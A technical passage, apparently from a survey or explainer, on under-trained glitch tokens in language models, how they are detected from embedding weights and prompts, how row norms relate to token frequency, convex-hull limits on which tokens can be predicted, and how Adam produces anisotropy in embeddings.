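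This pattern doesn't hold in every model, so distance from the average row is a poor general test for odd tokens. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins report that their odd tokens are also close to the average row in GPT-2 small (a distance of about 1.53, against a mean of 3.39), but are among the farthest from it in GPT-2 XL (about 3.33, against 1.84). Both models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The output gradient should bring unseen rows close to one another, but it doesn't determine where the average row lies relative to them. Even in GPT-2 small, the 20 tokens farthest from the average include "inventoryQuantity" and "isSpecialOrderable", both on their list of odd tokens.

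The tokens also caused strange behavior. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, then retested the failures on ChatGPT. Of the 374 tokens that remained, they classed about 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". Failing to repeat a token doesn't prove that its row is untrained. In the confused group, for example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", presumably because it had seen the fragment almost only inside that word.

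Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the tokenizer's training text included web pages that the models' training text left out. Their third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traces "isSpecialOrderable" and several similar tokens to the code of an online shop, while SolidGoldMagikarp was the name of a Reddit user. A later post, *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, checked 20,610 files of OpenWebText. "EStreamFrame" was in none of them, and " practition" was in 13, mostly in misspellings and words broken across lines. Rarity explains most of Rumbelow and Watkins's list, but ".[", which is also on it, was in 20,604 of the files. The post suggests that a common token can also cause trouble if it does little to help predict the text after it.

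### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo turned these observations into an automatic method with three steps.

1. They sort the vocabulary into special tokens, partial characters, unreachable tokens and the rest. They leave partial characters and unreachable tokens out of the later steps, because it is hard to write a test prompt that contains them.
2. They rank the other tokens by an indicator computed from the weights. For an untied model, this is the norm of the token's W_E row, and the shortest rows are the most suspicious. For a tied model, they start with a reference set of tokens that are known to be unused, such as padding rows, placeholders or impossible bytes. They average the rows of this set and compute each token's cosine distance from that average, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Here, the tokens with the smallest distances are the most suspicious.
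3. They test the most suspicious 2% with three prompts that make the token easy to predict, for example by showing a device that copies its input many times over. If the model never gives the token a probability of at least 1%, they count it as confirmed.

Land and Bartolo used the public training data of OLMo v1.7 to check the indicators against actual token counts. The two were strongly correlated over the whole range of frequencies. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 met the criterion for confirmation, compared with 175 when they tested only the top 2%.

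| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 999 | 49 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Apart from vocabulary size, their number depended most on how well the tokenizer's training text matched the model's. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has four times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 Medium. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and weights were trained on the same dataset, has only 10 confirmed tokens. The two Gemma models share a tokenizer, but one has four times as many confirmed tokens as the other,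 so the count also depends on the individual model.

Cosine distance has a problem described in the previous section, which is that adding the same vector to every row of W_U changes the cosine similarities without changing the model's predictions. Land and Bartolo tried centering the matrix first and found no consistent benefit. Centering changed the number of confirmed tokens from 306 to 302 in Command R and from 3,161 to 3,310 in Gemma 2B. The method is less reliable for tokens that occur only as inputs, which fail the prompts even though their W_E rows are well trained. It can also miss tokens that cause errors in normal use but pass the very repetitive prompts.

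### Later detectors and what they measure

Other researchers define glitch tokens by behavior alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if a model failed any task. They found 7,895 among the 182,517 tokens of three tokenizers. These tokens tended to cluster in embedding space, so their detector, GlitchHunter, links tokens with nearby embeddings into a graph, divides the graph into clusters and tests the suspicious ones. It found 63% of the glitch tokens on average while using 73% fewer queries than testing every token.

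Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token and measure the entropy of its prediction, −Σ p log p, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. From one token, the method looks at the 32 nearest rows of the embedding matrix and uses the gradient to estimate their entropies:

H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (e_t − e_t₀).

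The search tests the eight most promising tokens and continues from the one with the highest entropy. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it picked were glitch tokens, about 10% more than earlier methods found. Because it looks for uncertainty, the search could miss tokens that trigger a confident wrong answer, as " SolidGoldMagikarp" did with "distribute". *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) proposes singular value decomposition as another check, which doesn't require running the model.

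The behavioral definition gives far higher counts. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the repeating, spelling and counting tasks on every token of ten models. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one task for 29,451 tokens, or 11.9% of its vocabulary, and failed to repeat 16,884 of them. Most of these can't be untrained in the sense used here. A model may have learned what a token means and still miscount its letters, because it receives the token's ID rather than its letters. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B have the same vocabulary, but the 8B model fails on 22,026 tokens and the 70B model on 15,878.

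Two of the repairs that Tang and colleagues compare help test whether glitch tokens fail because of their embedding rows. GlitchEdit mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbors, and fixes an average of 58% of glitch tokens. This is direct evidence that the row contributes to the failure, although in tied models the edit also changes the unembedding. GlitchPatch fixes 85% without changing the weights, by replacing the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. This is weaker evidence of poor training, because splitting even a well-trained token into smaller pieces makes it easier to spell and count.

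### Under-trained tokens in code models

Code produces many under-trained tokens because one project can repeat a long variable name thousands of times. Byte-pair encoding chooses tokens only by frequency, so it gives the name a token even if no other project uses it. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, used Land and Bartolo's indicators to rank the tokens of three code models, then classified the 2% of each vocabulary ranked most likely to be under-trained.

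| Type of token | StarCoder2 3B | CodeGemma 7B | Qwen2.5 Coder 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable and function names, whole or partial | 44.0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Other Latin words | 24.7% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Punctuation | 12.2% | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| Non-Latin words and characters | 2.6% | 60.9% | 92.9% |

The 44% for StarCoder2 is a share of the tokens that the indicators rank as most suspicious. Chizhov and colleagues didn't use prompts to confirm that these tokens are under-trained. The other two models have vocabularies several times as large, which leave room for many rare non-Latin strings.

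One StarCoder2 token is a long string of placeholder text that begins "Loremipum", a typo that makes the token useless elsewhere. Land and Bartolo traced it to a single document that demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate tokens it merges to build such a long token, and many of them are under-trained too.

Chizhov and colleagues then trained a tokenizer on code and recorded how many projects contained each merged pair. Some of the first 5,000 merges came from a single project, including "PHPFHIR". They propose skipping pairs that occur in too few projects, or multiplying a pair's frequency by the logarithm of the number of projects before choosing the next merge. When they required at least 20 projects for a tokenizer trained on Java, the number of distinct tokens it used on new code rose from 19,585 to 20,741, and compression improved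 slightly. Small models trained with the modified tokenizers had substantially fewer under-trained tokens.

### How untrained rows distort averages and neighbors

A small share of untrained rows can shift the average row substantially because they point in the same direction, while ordinary rows largely cancel out. Pythia 12B has 411 padding rows and 214 rows for tokens that never occur in the training data. These 625 rows make up 1.2% of the matrix. Suppose all rows of W_U have length 1, the average of the ordinary rows has length 0.05, and the unused rows are identical. The ordinary rows then contribute a vector of length 0.049 to the overall average, and the unused rows contribute a vector of length 0.012, a quarter as long. Centering the matrix with this average would subtract the unused rows' contribution from every ordinary row, even though it has nothing to do with ordinary text.

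Lists of nearest neighbors are affected more. In GPT-J, a typical row is 1.00 from the average row. The offsets of two unrelated tokens from the average are roughly perpendicular, so the tokens are about √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, apart. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is almost at the average, so it is only about 1.00 from a typical token. An ordinary token is closer than that only if the cosine similarity of the two offsets is above 0.5. If a token has no ordinary token that close, " SolidGoldMagikarp" and the 27 tokens beside it will be at the top of its list.

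Cosine similarity doesn't remove the problem. If two unrelated ordinary rows have a cosine similarity of 0.25 because both contain the average row, the average row has a similarity of √0.25, or 0.5, with each of them. Rumbelow and Watkins saw the effect when they listed nearest neighbors by cosine distance and the odd tokens appeared on the lists of almost every token they tried.

### How to split a vocabulary

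The following procedure separates the classes before any other analysis.

1. Compare the number of rows with the number of entries in the tokenizer, and set aside the padding rows. Some tokenizers give padding rows names. GPT-J's has 143 such dummy tokens, which Rumbelow and Watkins removed before making their lists.
2. List the special tokens and find out which ones training used, and at what stage. If both the pretrained and the chat version of an untied model are available, compare their W_E matrices. A row without any gradient is either unchanged or shorter by the same factor as other such rows, while the row of a newly trained chat marker has changed direction.
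3. Convert every token to text and back to find the unreachable ones. Set aside the 13 impossible bytes, and put partial characters in a group of their own, since this test doesn't work for them.
4. Build a reference set from padding rows, placeholders and impossible bytes. Check that their W_U rows point in similar directions, and drop any that don't, because training may have used them after all. Developers of a new model can create a reference set in advance. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on multilingual tokenizers, added a few dummy tokens that never occurred in training and looked for the tokens closest to their average.
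5. Compute the cosine distance from the reference set for all remaining tokens and, in an untied model, the norms of their W_E rows. In most models, a histogram shows a separate peak near zero that contains the under-trained tokens. If training didn't apply weight decay to W_E, rely on W_U.
6. Check the tokens near the cutoff against training counts if they are public, or with prompts if they aren't. Because under-training is a matter of degree, repeat any important result with a stricter and a looser cutoff.
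7. Recompute the average row from the ordinary tokens alone, and use that average to center W_U.

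## What the length of a token's vector shows

A short row is a sign that its token was poorly trained. If row length tracked token frequency across the whole vocabulary, anyone with a model's weights could estimate how often each token occurred in the training data, even if the developer kept that data secret.

The idea is plausible for W_E, because an input row gets a gradient only when the model reads its token. *TIDE* (2026) derives an upper limit for the expected sum of squared gradients that a rare token's row receives over τ training steps:

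τ · f · N · G²,

where f is the token's share of the text, N the number of tokens in a batch and G a bound on the size of a gradient. The limit is proportional to the token's frequency. With the paper's example batch of 16,384 tokens, a token that makes up 8.3 billionths of the text turns up in about one batch in 7,400, and a token that makes up 0.83% is in practically every batch. But more gradient doesn't have to mean a longer row, since updates can cancel out or shorten it.

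### Four models measured against their unused rows

Zhang and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that reads only bytes, keeping little more of its embedding and unembedding matrices than the 256 single-byte rows in each. They estimated how much training those rows had already received in two ways.

Zhang and colleagues first counted tokens by running 540 MB of public text in 33 languages through the models' tokenizers. The text included web pages, Wikipedia, chat logs, code and mathematics. Because the developers have not published their training mixtures, Zhang and colleagues weighted the counts by six assumed mixtures. Their base mixture is 40% English, 25% Chinese, 15% code, 10% other languages, 5% mathematics and 5% dialogue. Single bytes made up 13% to 36% of the tokens in the main Qwen3.8 samples, but nearly all were digits, punctuation and other plain ASCII characters. The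 high bytes (0x80 to 0xFF), which the tokenizer needs only for characters without a token of their own, made up 0.15% to 0.27% of tokens in five of the mixtures. They made up 0.66% in the sixth, which gives 10% of the text to less common languages.

The second step was to measure row norms in four untied models. Unused rows gave a baseline for zero exposure, and the rows for ordinary tokens gave a curve of norm against the frequencies found in the count.

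| Model | Unused rows | Median input norm, unused | Median input norm, ordinary | Peak of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 243 | 0.228 | 0.93 | 1.11, at 1 token in 5,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 243 | 0.199 | 0.89 | 0.96, at 1 in 180,000 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 478 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.86, at 1 in 56,000 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 3 | 0.019 | 1.60 | None, still rising at 1.75 |

The clearest result is that, in all four models, the only high bytes whose input rows are less than half as long as the median ordinary row are the 13 that valid UTF-8 can't contain. In Qwen3.8-27B, the lengths of twelve of these rows fall within the range of the padding rows, and the thirteenth, 0xFE, is outside it by 0.0002. This list follows from the rules of UTF-8 alone, so the match is strong evidence that length separates rows that training never reached from the rest.

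The norms also showed training exposure that the count missed. The bytes 0xF1 to 0xF3 never occurred in the 540 MB, yet their rows in Qwen3.8-27B have norms of 0.70 to 0.95, far above the baseline. No assigned character begins with 0xF1, so that byte presumably came from corrupted or binary data in the training set.

### Where the curve folds

In Qwen3.8-27B, the median input norm rises from 0.78 for tokens that occur about once in 180 million tokens to 1.11 for those that occur once in 5,600, then falls to 1.05 for the most frequent tokens. The rank correlation between norm and frequency is 0.68 for the input rows of ordinary tokens and 0.03 for their output rows. The low-frequency end of the curve is uncertain because tokens that rare can have occurred only a few times in the sample.

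Because the curve folds back, one norm can correspond to two frequencies. In Qwen3.8-27B, a row with a norm of 1.05 could belong to one of the most common tokens or to a much rarer one on the rising part of the curve. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fold to frequent tokens being pulled toward a common direction, but they did not test this explanation. The two Qwen models share a vocabulary, yet their curves peak at frequencies about 30 times apart, so the tokenizer can't be the cause.

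Zhang and colleagues estimated a byte's frequency from its norm by taking the median frequency of all ordinary tokens with a norm within 0.01 of the byte's. For the typical legal high byte, the estimate was 11% below the counted frequency in MiniMax and a quarter of the counted frequency in Qwen3.8-27B. It was only about one-fiftieth of the counted frequency in Qwen3.5-9B and one-sixtieth in MiniCPM5-2B. The high bytes in those last two models are frequent enough to lie beyond the fold, so the estimate used rare tokens with the same norm.

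The correlation between norm and frequency across the whole vocabulary also may not hold within a group of tokens. Among the high bytes of Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation is only 0.10 for input rows but 0.55 for output rows, the reverse of the pattern for ordinary tokens. In Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation for the bytes' input rows is −0.65, so the more frequent bytes have shorter rows. In MiniMax, the norms of the bytes' input rows correlate with frequency, but the output correlation is only 0.06. Estimating frequencies from norms therefore requires a separate calibration for each model and matrix, and gives the right order of magnitude at best. Even then, the norms reflect all of a model's training, including fine-tuning after pretraining.

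### Long rows for rare phrases in GPT-OSS

In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, some rare tokens have unusually long rows in W_E. About 936 tokens form a small group centred near 2 in a histogram of the row norms. The group is mostly reserved special tokens, along with bytes such as 0xF5 to 0xFF. It also contains token 20,373, whose five bytes are the Chinese name for Macau without its first byte. This token is probably a leftover from byte-pair merging.

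The longest English rows belong to " accordingly" (246.7), " code" (243.7), "ocode" (235.1) and "The" (233.2). The tokenizer produces "ocode" when it splits " pseudocode" into " pseud" and "ocode". Other words near the top include "Moreover", "Let's", " logic" and " thereby". Most of these words are very common or typical of step-by-step reasoning, especially about code.

Outside the Latin alphabet, the tokens with the longest rows include several Abkhaz words and many Chinese advertising phrases for lotteries, gambling and adult websites, with norms of about 195 to 214. One phrase means "only fine things here" and another "daily good lottery". Spam pages repeat such phrases so often that byte-pair encoding gives them their own tokens, although text selected for training a model should contain few of them.

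Weight decay could explain the norms. It would shrink the rows of tokens that never occurred in training towards zero. If the last stage of training was reinforcement learning on code and reasoning, it would have kept updating the rows of words used there while all other rows shrank a little. However, developers often exempt embeddings from weight decay, in which case the short rows could have kept their starting values. Random starting values with a standard deviation of 0.037 would give a row of 2,880 numbers a norm of about 2. Both explanations imply that the tokens with short rows never occurred in training.

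Neither explains the long rows of the spam phrases. If weight decay was shrinking everything outside code and reasoning, it should have shrunk these too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 result by Pinto and colleagues that weight decay affects low-frequency tokens most.

The optimizer may be part of the answer. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. When a token appears after a long gap, that size comes almost entirely from the new gradient, so the gradient's magnitude cancels out. With common settings (β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95), one isolated gradient eventually moves each coordinate by about 5.8 times the learning rate, whatever its size. A spam phrase that always appears on the same kind of page may get similar gradients each time, so its steps add up, while a common word appears in varied contexts, so its steps partly offset each other. Confirming this hypothesis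 would take a controlled training run.

### Testing whether the models know the phrases

A September 2025 test checked whether OpenAI's models had learned 50 Chinese tokens with some of the longest rows. GPT-5's weights are closed, but it uses the same text tokens as GPT-OSS. GPT-5, its Mini and Nano versions and the two GPT-OSS models had to translate each token and name its language, with four attempts per model. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases were translatable.

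GPT-5 answered correctly all four times for 18 of the tokens, including the names of a Chinese nationalist website and an adult website. For 11 tokens, none of the five models ever answered correctly. Since all 50 rows are long, a long row does not guarantee that a model can interpret the token correctly.

The number of correct answers also had a rank correlation of 0.448 with the number of GitHub search hits for the phrase. GitHub hosts both spam pages that contain these phrases and lists of strings for content filters to block.

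A correct translation is good evidence that the phrase occurred in the training data, but not that OpenAI trained on adult websites. Blocklists, hacked web pages and spam comments contain the same words. The correlation with GitHub is only moderate, and it could arise because phrases common on GitHub are common all over the web. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a phrase was absent, because it may have occurred too rarely for the model to learn its meaning.

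### Long rows for rare tokens in GPT-2

In GPT-2 small, rare tokens typically have long unembedding rows. Yamagiwa and colleagues plotted the norms of these rows and found that many of the longest belonged to low-frequency tokens, including glitch tokens. A few glitch tokens had short rows.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also found a relationship between these norms and the model's predictions. GPT-2's final normalization ends by adding a learned vector β, which is the same for every text. If z is the normalized vector before this addition, the logit of token j is

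u_j · (z + β) = u_j · z + u_j · β.

The second term acts as a fixed bonus or penalty for the token. It tends to be more negative for longer rows, even after centering, so the long rows of rare tokens help keep those tokens' probabilities low. We would expect this from the output gradient, which keeps pushing the rows of rarely correct tokens in similar directions.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | Matrix | How length relates to frequency |
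|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | W_E | Rises, then falls for the most frequent tokens |
| Qwen3.8-27B | W_U | No overall relation |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | W_E | Rises throughout |
| GPT-OSS | W_E | Unused tokens are shortest, but some rare phrases are very long |
| GPT-2 small | Tied | Rare tokens tend to have long rows |

These results can all be true because the rows were trained in different ways. An unused token's input row stays short if it started short, while its output row keeps receiving updates and may grow. In a tied model, those output updates can give a rare token a long row even though the token hardly ever appears in the input. Weight decay and the optimizer determine how far a row moves for a given set of gradients.

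The relation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector also depends on the range of frequencies compared. In Qwen3.8-27B, length tends to increase with frequency from unused tokens to ordinary ones, then decrease from common words to very common ones. Lopardo and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in the output rows of OLMo-1B early in training, when its input rows had barely changed.

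Studies also measure different quantities. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) finds that frequent tokens tend to be closer to the centre of the embeddings in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models. The correlation between the logarithm of a token's frequency and its average distance from the centre during training is about −0.5. But a row close to the average row can still be long if the average row is long. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) uses the variance of the numbers in a row, which equals the squared norm divided by d if the numbers average zero. This variance has a correlation of −0.63 with token counts, so rare tokens tend to have higher variance.

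### What length does in the model

The longer a token's input row is, the more its direction dominates the residual stream, and the larger the updates must be to change that direction. If a model normalizes the first block's input, the row's length doesn't directly affect what that block computes, because normalization gives every vector the same size. For example, if we double the toy model's row for "cat" from (2, 1) to (4, 2), the first layer still adds about (1, 2). The sum is now (5, 4), which is closer to the original direction of "cat" than the earlier sum of (3, 3).

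The layers still receive information about a token's frequency after normalization. *Weight-based Analysis* found that one attention head's preference for attending to a token, computed from the weights after normalization, has a rank correlation of −0.68 with the token's frequency. The direction of a row therefore also carries information about frequency.

The length of an output row acts on the logit directly. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, write the dot product in terms of lengths and the angle θ between the row and the final vector:

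logit = ‖u_j‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ.

In the toy model, the row of "ran" is (1, 1) and its logit is 1.6. Doubling the row doubles the logit to 3.2, which is higher than the 2.8 of "sat". But doubling the row of "the" lowers its logit from −1.2 to −2.4, because this row points away from the final vector. Lengthening a row increases the size of its logit without changing the sign, so a long row makes a token more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. We therefore can't tell how probable a token is from the norm of its output row without knowing the angles. An analyst should also center W_U before comparing norms.

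### Tokens that can never come first

Some tokens can never be the top prediction because of where their output rows lie, and "dog" is one of them in the toy model. The model's output rows are (1, −1) for "the", (2, −1) for "cat", (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 2) for "sat" and (1, 1) for "ran". If the final vector is (a, b), the logit is a for "dog", a − b for "the" and a + b for "ran". Then "dog" beats "the" only if b is positive and beats "ran" only if b is negative, so it can't beat both, whatever the layers compute.

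The reason is that the row of "dog" is exactly halfway between those of "the" and "ran", so its logit is always the average of theirs. More generally, the convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it's the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If a row u lies inside the convex hull of other rows, it is a weighted average of them,

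u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_k u_k,

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. For any final vector x, the logit u · x is then the same weighted average of the other logits, and an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. In the toy model, no final vector of any length gives "dog" a probability above 20.8%, when five equally likely tokens would have 20% each.

A row's position matters more than its length here. If we reverse the row of "dog" to (−1, 0), its length is still 1, but it lies outside the hull of the other rows, and the final vector (−1.41, 0) gives "dog" a probability of 73%. Stretching the row in its original direction also moves it outside the hull, but only once its length exceeds 1.5, where it crosses the line between "cat" and "ran". Adding the same vector to every row can change their lengths, but it doesn't change a row's position relative to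 the hull.

Demeter and colleagues proved that an interior word can't be more probable than every word on the hull, and looked for interior words in small recurrent networks, an older type of language model. In one model, their approximate test classed 6,155 words as interior with 50 dimensions and 2,064 with 200. In the 100-dimensional version, the 500 interior words that reached the highest probabilities in the training text peaked at 0.018% on average, compared with 89.2% for the top 500 other words. Interior words tended to have short rows, but in a second type of model, non-interior words with rows of similar length reached higher probabilities.

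Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximate test with an exact one. For each token t, they look for a final vector x that satisfies

(u_j − u_t) · x < 0 for every other token j,

with an extra term if the model adds a constant to each logit. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, either finds such an x or proves that there is none. This is slow for a large vocabulary, so they first try a shortcut. They start with x equal to the token's own row. If another token wins, they reflect x across the boundary between the two tokens and try again, up to 2,500 times.

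For "cat" in the toy model, the search succeeds on the first attempt. For "dog", it starts at (1, 0), where "cat" wins. The first reflection moves it to (0, 1), where "sat" wins, and the second to (0.8, −0.6), where "cat" wins again. The search never finds a point where "dog" wins, however many steps it takes, and the exact test then determines whether such a point exists.

Grivas and colleagues found no such tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. The shortcut needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. They found some in 13 of 143 translation models, all from one collection of models with 512 dimensions. Most of these tokens were single characters or noise, and only two were word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that their code again found none in two more transformer language models.

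The problem is rare in higher dimensions because there are many more directions in which a row can stick out. In experiments by Grivas and colleagues with random matrices of 10,000 rows, 30 dimensions were enough to make interior rows unlikely. Current models have thousands of dimensions, so ordinary tokens probably avoid the problem, though trained rows aren't random. Tokens with identical rows are an exception, such as the 478 reserved tokens in MiniCPM5-2B. They share one output row, so they always have the same logit and none of them can have the highest logit on its own.

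A large vocabulary doesn't by itself force any token into the interior. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give any chosen token a probability as close to 1 as desired. This is possible because all the rows can be placed on a circle, where none is inside the hull of the others. But with 200,000 tokens, neighbouring rows would be so close that the product of the two lengths in the logit formula would have to be about 10 billion to separate them clearly.

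Training may also fail to find an arrangement even when one exists. Godey and Artzi trained a model with 576 dimensions on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. Such a model can represent the language almost perfectly, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens it didn't learn to repeat reliably at any learning rate they tried. They attribute this to the output layer, which passes only a small part of the error signal back to the other layers.

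Text often has several good continuations, so a model also needs to rank groups of tokens above the rest. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examines when a model with h dimensions can make any chosen set of k tokens equally likely and exclude all others. This requires every set of k rows to form a face of the hull, such as an edge when k is 2. The toy model can't do it for "the" and "ran", because the line between their rows runs through the interior. For a large vocabulary, a suitable arrangement of rows exists if and only if k is at most h/2. GPT-OSS-120B has 2,880 dimensions, so the limit would be 1,440 tokens for the best possible matrix, and it may be lower for a trained one. But Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to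 a fairly large number of top tokens, and their experiments on trained matrices support the result.

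## The shared direction and how to measure distance between tokens

Analysts usually judge how similar two tokens are by the angle between their rows. This works poorly when the rows are anisotropic, meaning that they point in some directions more than others. Most commonly, they cluster in a cone on one side of the origin, so two tokens picked at random have a cosine similarity well above zero. The axis of the cone is the direction of the average row.

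### Two unrelated tokens that look alike

Suppose a vocabulary consists of four unrelated tokens with these invented rows. The average row is (3, 0).

| Token | Row | Row minus average |
|---|---|---|
| piano | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| tax | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| river | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| seven | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |

The cosine similarity of "piano" and "tax" is 12 / (√10 × 4), or 0.95, as we would expect for near synonyms. Subtracting the average row reduces it to 0. The rows of "tax" and "river" point in exactly the same direction before the subtraction and in opposite directions after it.

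The length of the average row gives a quick estimate of the effect. If every row has length 1 and the average row has length m, the average cosine similarity over all pairs in a large vocabulary is about m².

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) computed the cosine similarity of every pair of rows in the embedding matrices of 45 open models, and summarized each model by the mean plus two standard deviations. Random vectors would score about 2/√d, or 0.03 with 4,096 dimensions. Fourteen models scored above 0.2, and the other 31 scored below 0.1. Nearly all the high-scoring models are tied. For example, the tied Qwen3 4B scores 0.21 and the untied Qwen3 8B scores 0.06. But the two GPT-OSS models are untied and score 0.23 and 0.28, while the tied Gemma 3 27B scores 0.07, so tying can't be the whole explanation.

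Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) showed in *Too Much in Common* that the cone comes mostly from a common shift away from the origin. The rows spread out almost evenly around their average. "Anisotropy" can therefore mean either that the average row is far from the origin or that the rows spread unevenly around it. Subtracting the average row removes the shift but not the uneven spread.

### The push on rare tokens

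In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) found the cone in a tied transformer that translates English into German. Almost all pairs of words had positive cosine similarities. But word vectors from word2vec, an older method, surrounded the origin, as did the output rows of a small image classifier.

Gao and colleagues attributed the shared direction to the output gradient, which almost always pushes a rare token's row away from the final vector. They analyzed the extreme case of a token that never occurs, with the rest of the model held fixed. They proved that if some direction has a negative dot product with every final vector, the loss keeps falling as the token's row grows without limit in that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the final vectors doesn't contain the origin. For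 the final vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the direction (−1, 0) works. Adding a third final vector at (−1, 0) puts the origin inside the hull, so no direction works.

They argue that LayerNorm makes the condition almost certain to hold. LayerNorm confines the final vectors to a flat subspace with one dimension fewer, and its learned bias almost always moves that subspace off the origin. Most current models use root mean square normalization, which has no such bias, so the argument doesn't extend to them.

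Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested the role of rare tokens by intervening in training. They measured isotropy, the opposite of anisotropy, as

I(W) = min Z(a) / max Z(a), with Z(a) = Σ_j exp(w_j · a),

where w_j is the row of token j and a runs over the singular directions of the matrix. A value near 1 means that the rows favour no direction. In the four-token example, I(W) is 0.05 before centering and 1 after it.

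Yu and colleagues trained a six-layer model on Wikipedia text and kept the rows of the rarest 20% of tokens at their starting values. This raised isotropy from 0.29 to 0.74 for the whole matrix, and from 0.43 to 0.84 for the most frequent tokens, whose rows trained as usual. In a second experiment, they blocked only parts of the gradient on rare rows. Blocking the part that arises when another rare token is correct hardly helped, leaving isotropy at 0.32. Blocking the part that arises when a more common token is correct largely prevented the low isotropy.

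### How Adam moves the average row

The push on incorrect tokens doesn't by itself move the average row. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that the gradients of all the output rows add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to 1:

Σ_j (p_j − 1[j = y]) x = (1 − 1) x = 0.

Under plain gradient descent, the correct token's row moves towards the final vector by exactly as much as the other rows combined move away from it, so the average row does not change.

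Adam breaks this balance because it rescales each row's step separately. In the toy model from the first section, the final vector is (0.2, 1.4) and "sat" is the correct token. Adam's first step changes every coordinate by the learning rate η. The row of "sat" therefore moves by (η, η) and the other four rows each move by (−η, −η), so the average row moves by (−0.6η, −0.6η).

Adam scales each token's steps using a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency, so Adam enlarges the steps of rare tokens the most. This agrees with the experiments by Yu and colleagues. The modified optimizer, Coupled Adam, uses the same average for the whole vocabulary, so it scales every token's steps in the same way.

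| Model and training text | Optimizer | Average row's length relative to typical row | Word similarity score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M parameters, 20B tokens | Adam | 0.82 | 5 | 3.03 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 57 | 2.97 |
| 2.6B parameters, 52B tokens | Adam | 0.40 | 55 | 2.257 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.06 | 66 | 2.273 |
| 2.6B parameters, 210B tokens | Adam | 0.41 | 54 | 2.131 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 67 | 2.129 |

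The word similarity score is 100 times the correlation between the raw cosine similarity of two words' rows and human ratings of how related the words are. Part of the gain may come from removing the shift, in which case centering an ordinary model's rows would produce that part too.

When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the embeddings of the smallest model with gradient descent instead, the average row's relative length was only 0.02. These experiments are strong evidence that Adam causes most of the shift in tied models. Some of the shift remains with Coupled Adam, especially after long training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying causes the rest, but didn't test this. They cite a 2024 finding by Machina and Mercer that large Pythia models, which are untied, are less anisotropic than similar models. This makes sense for W_E, since the output gradient never acts directly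 on an untied input matrix.

Coupled Adam also reversed the correlation between a row's norm and its token's frequency, from −0.66 to 0.77 in the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. The large norms of rare tokens' rows in tied models such as GPT-2 may therefore also result from Adam.

### An account based on learning dynamics

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* offers a different explanation, which concerns the uneven spread more than the shift. It starts from the observation that the rows of frequent tokens move less during training than those of rare tokens.

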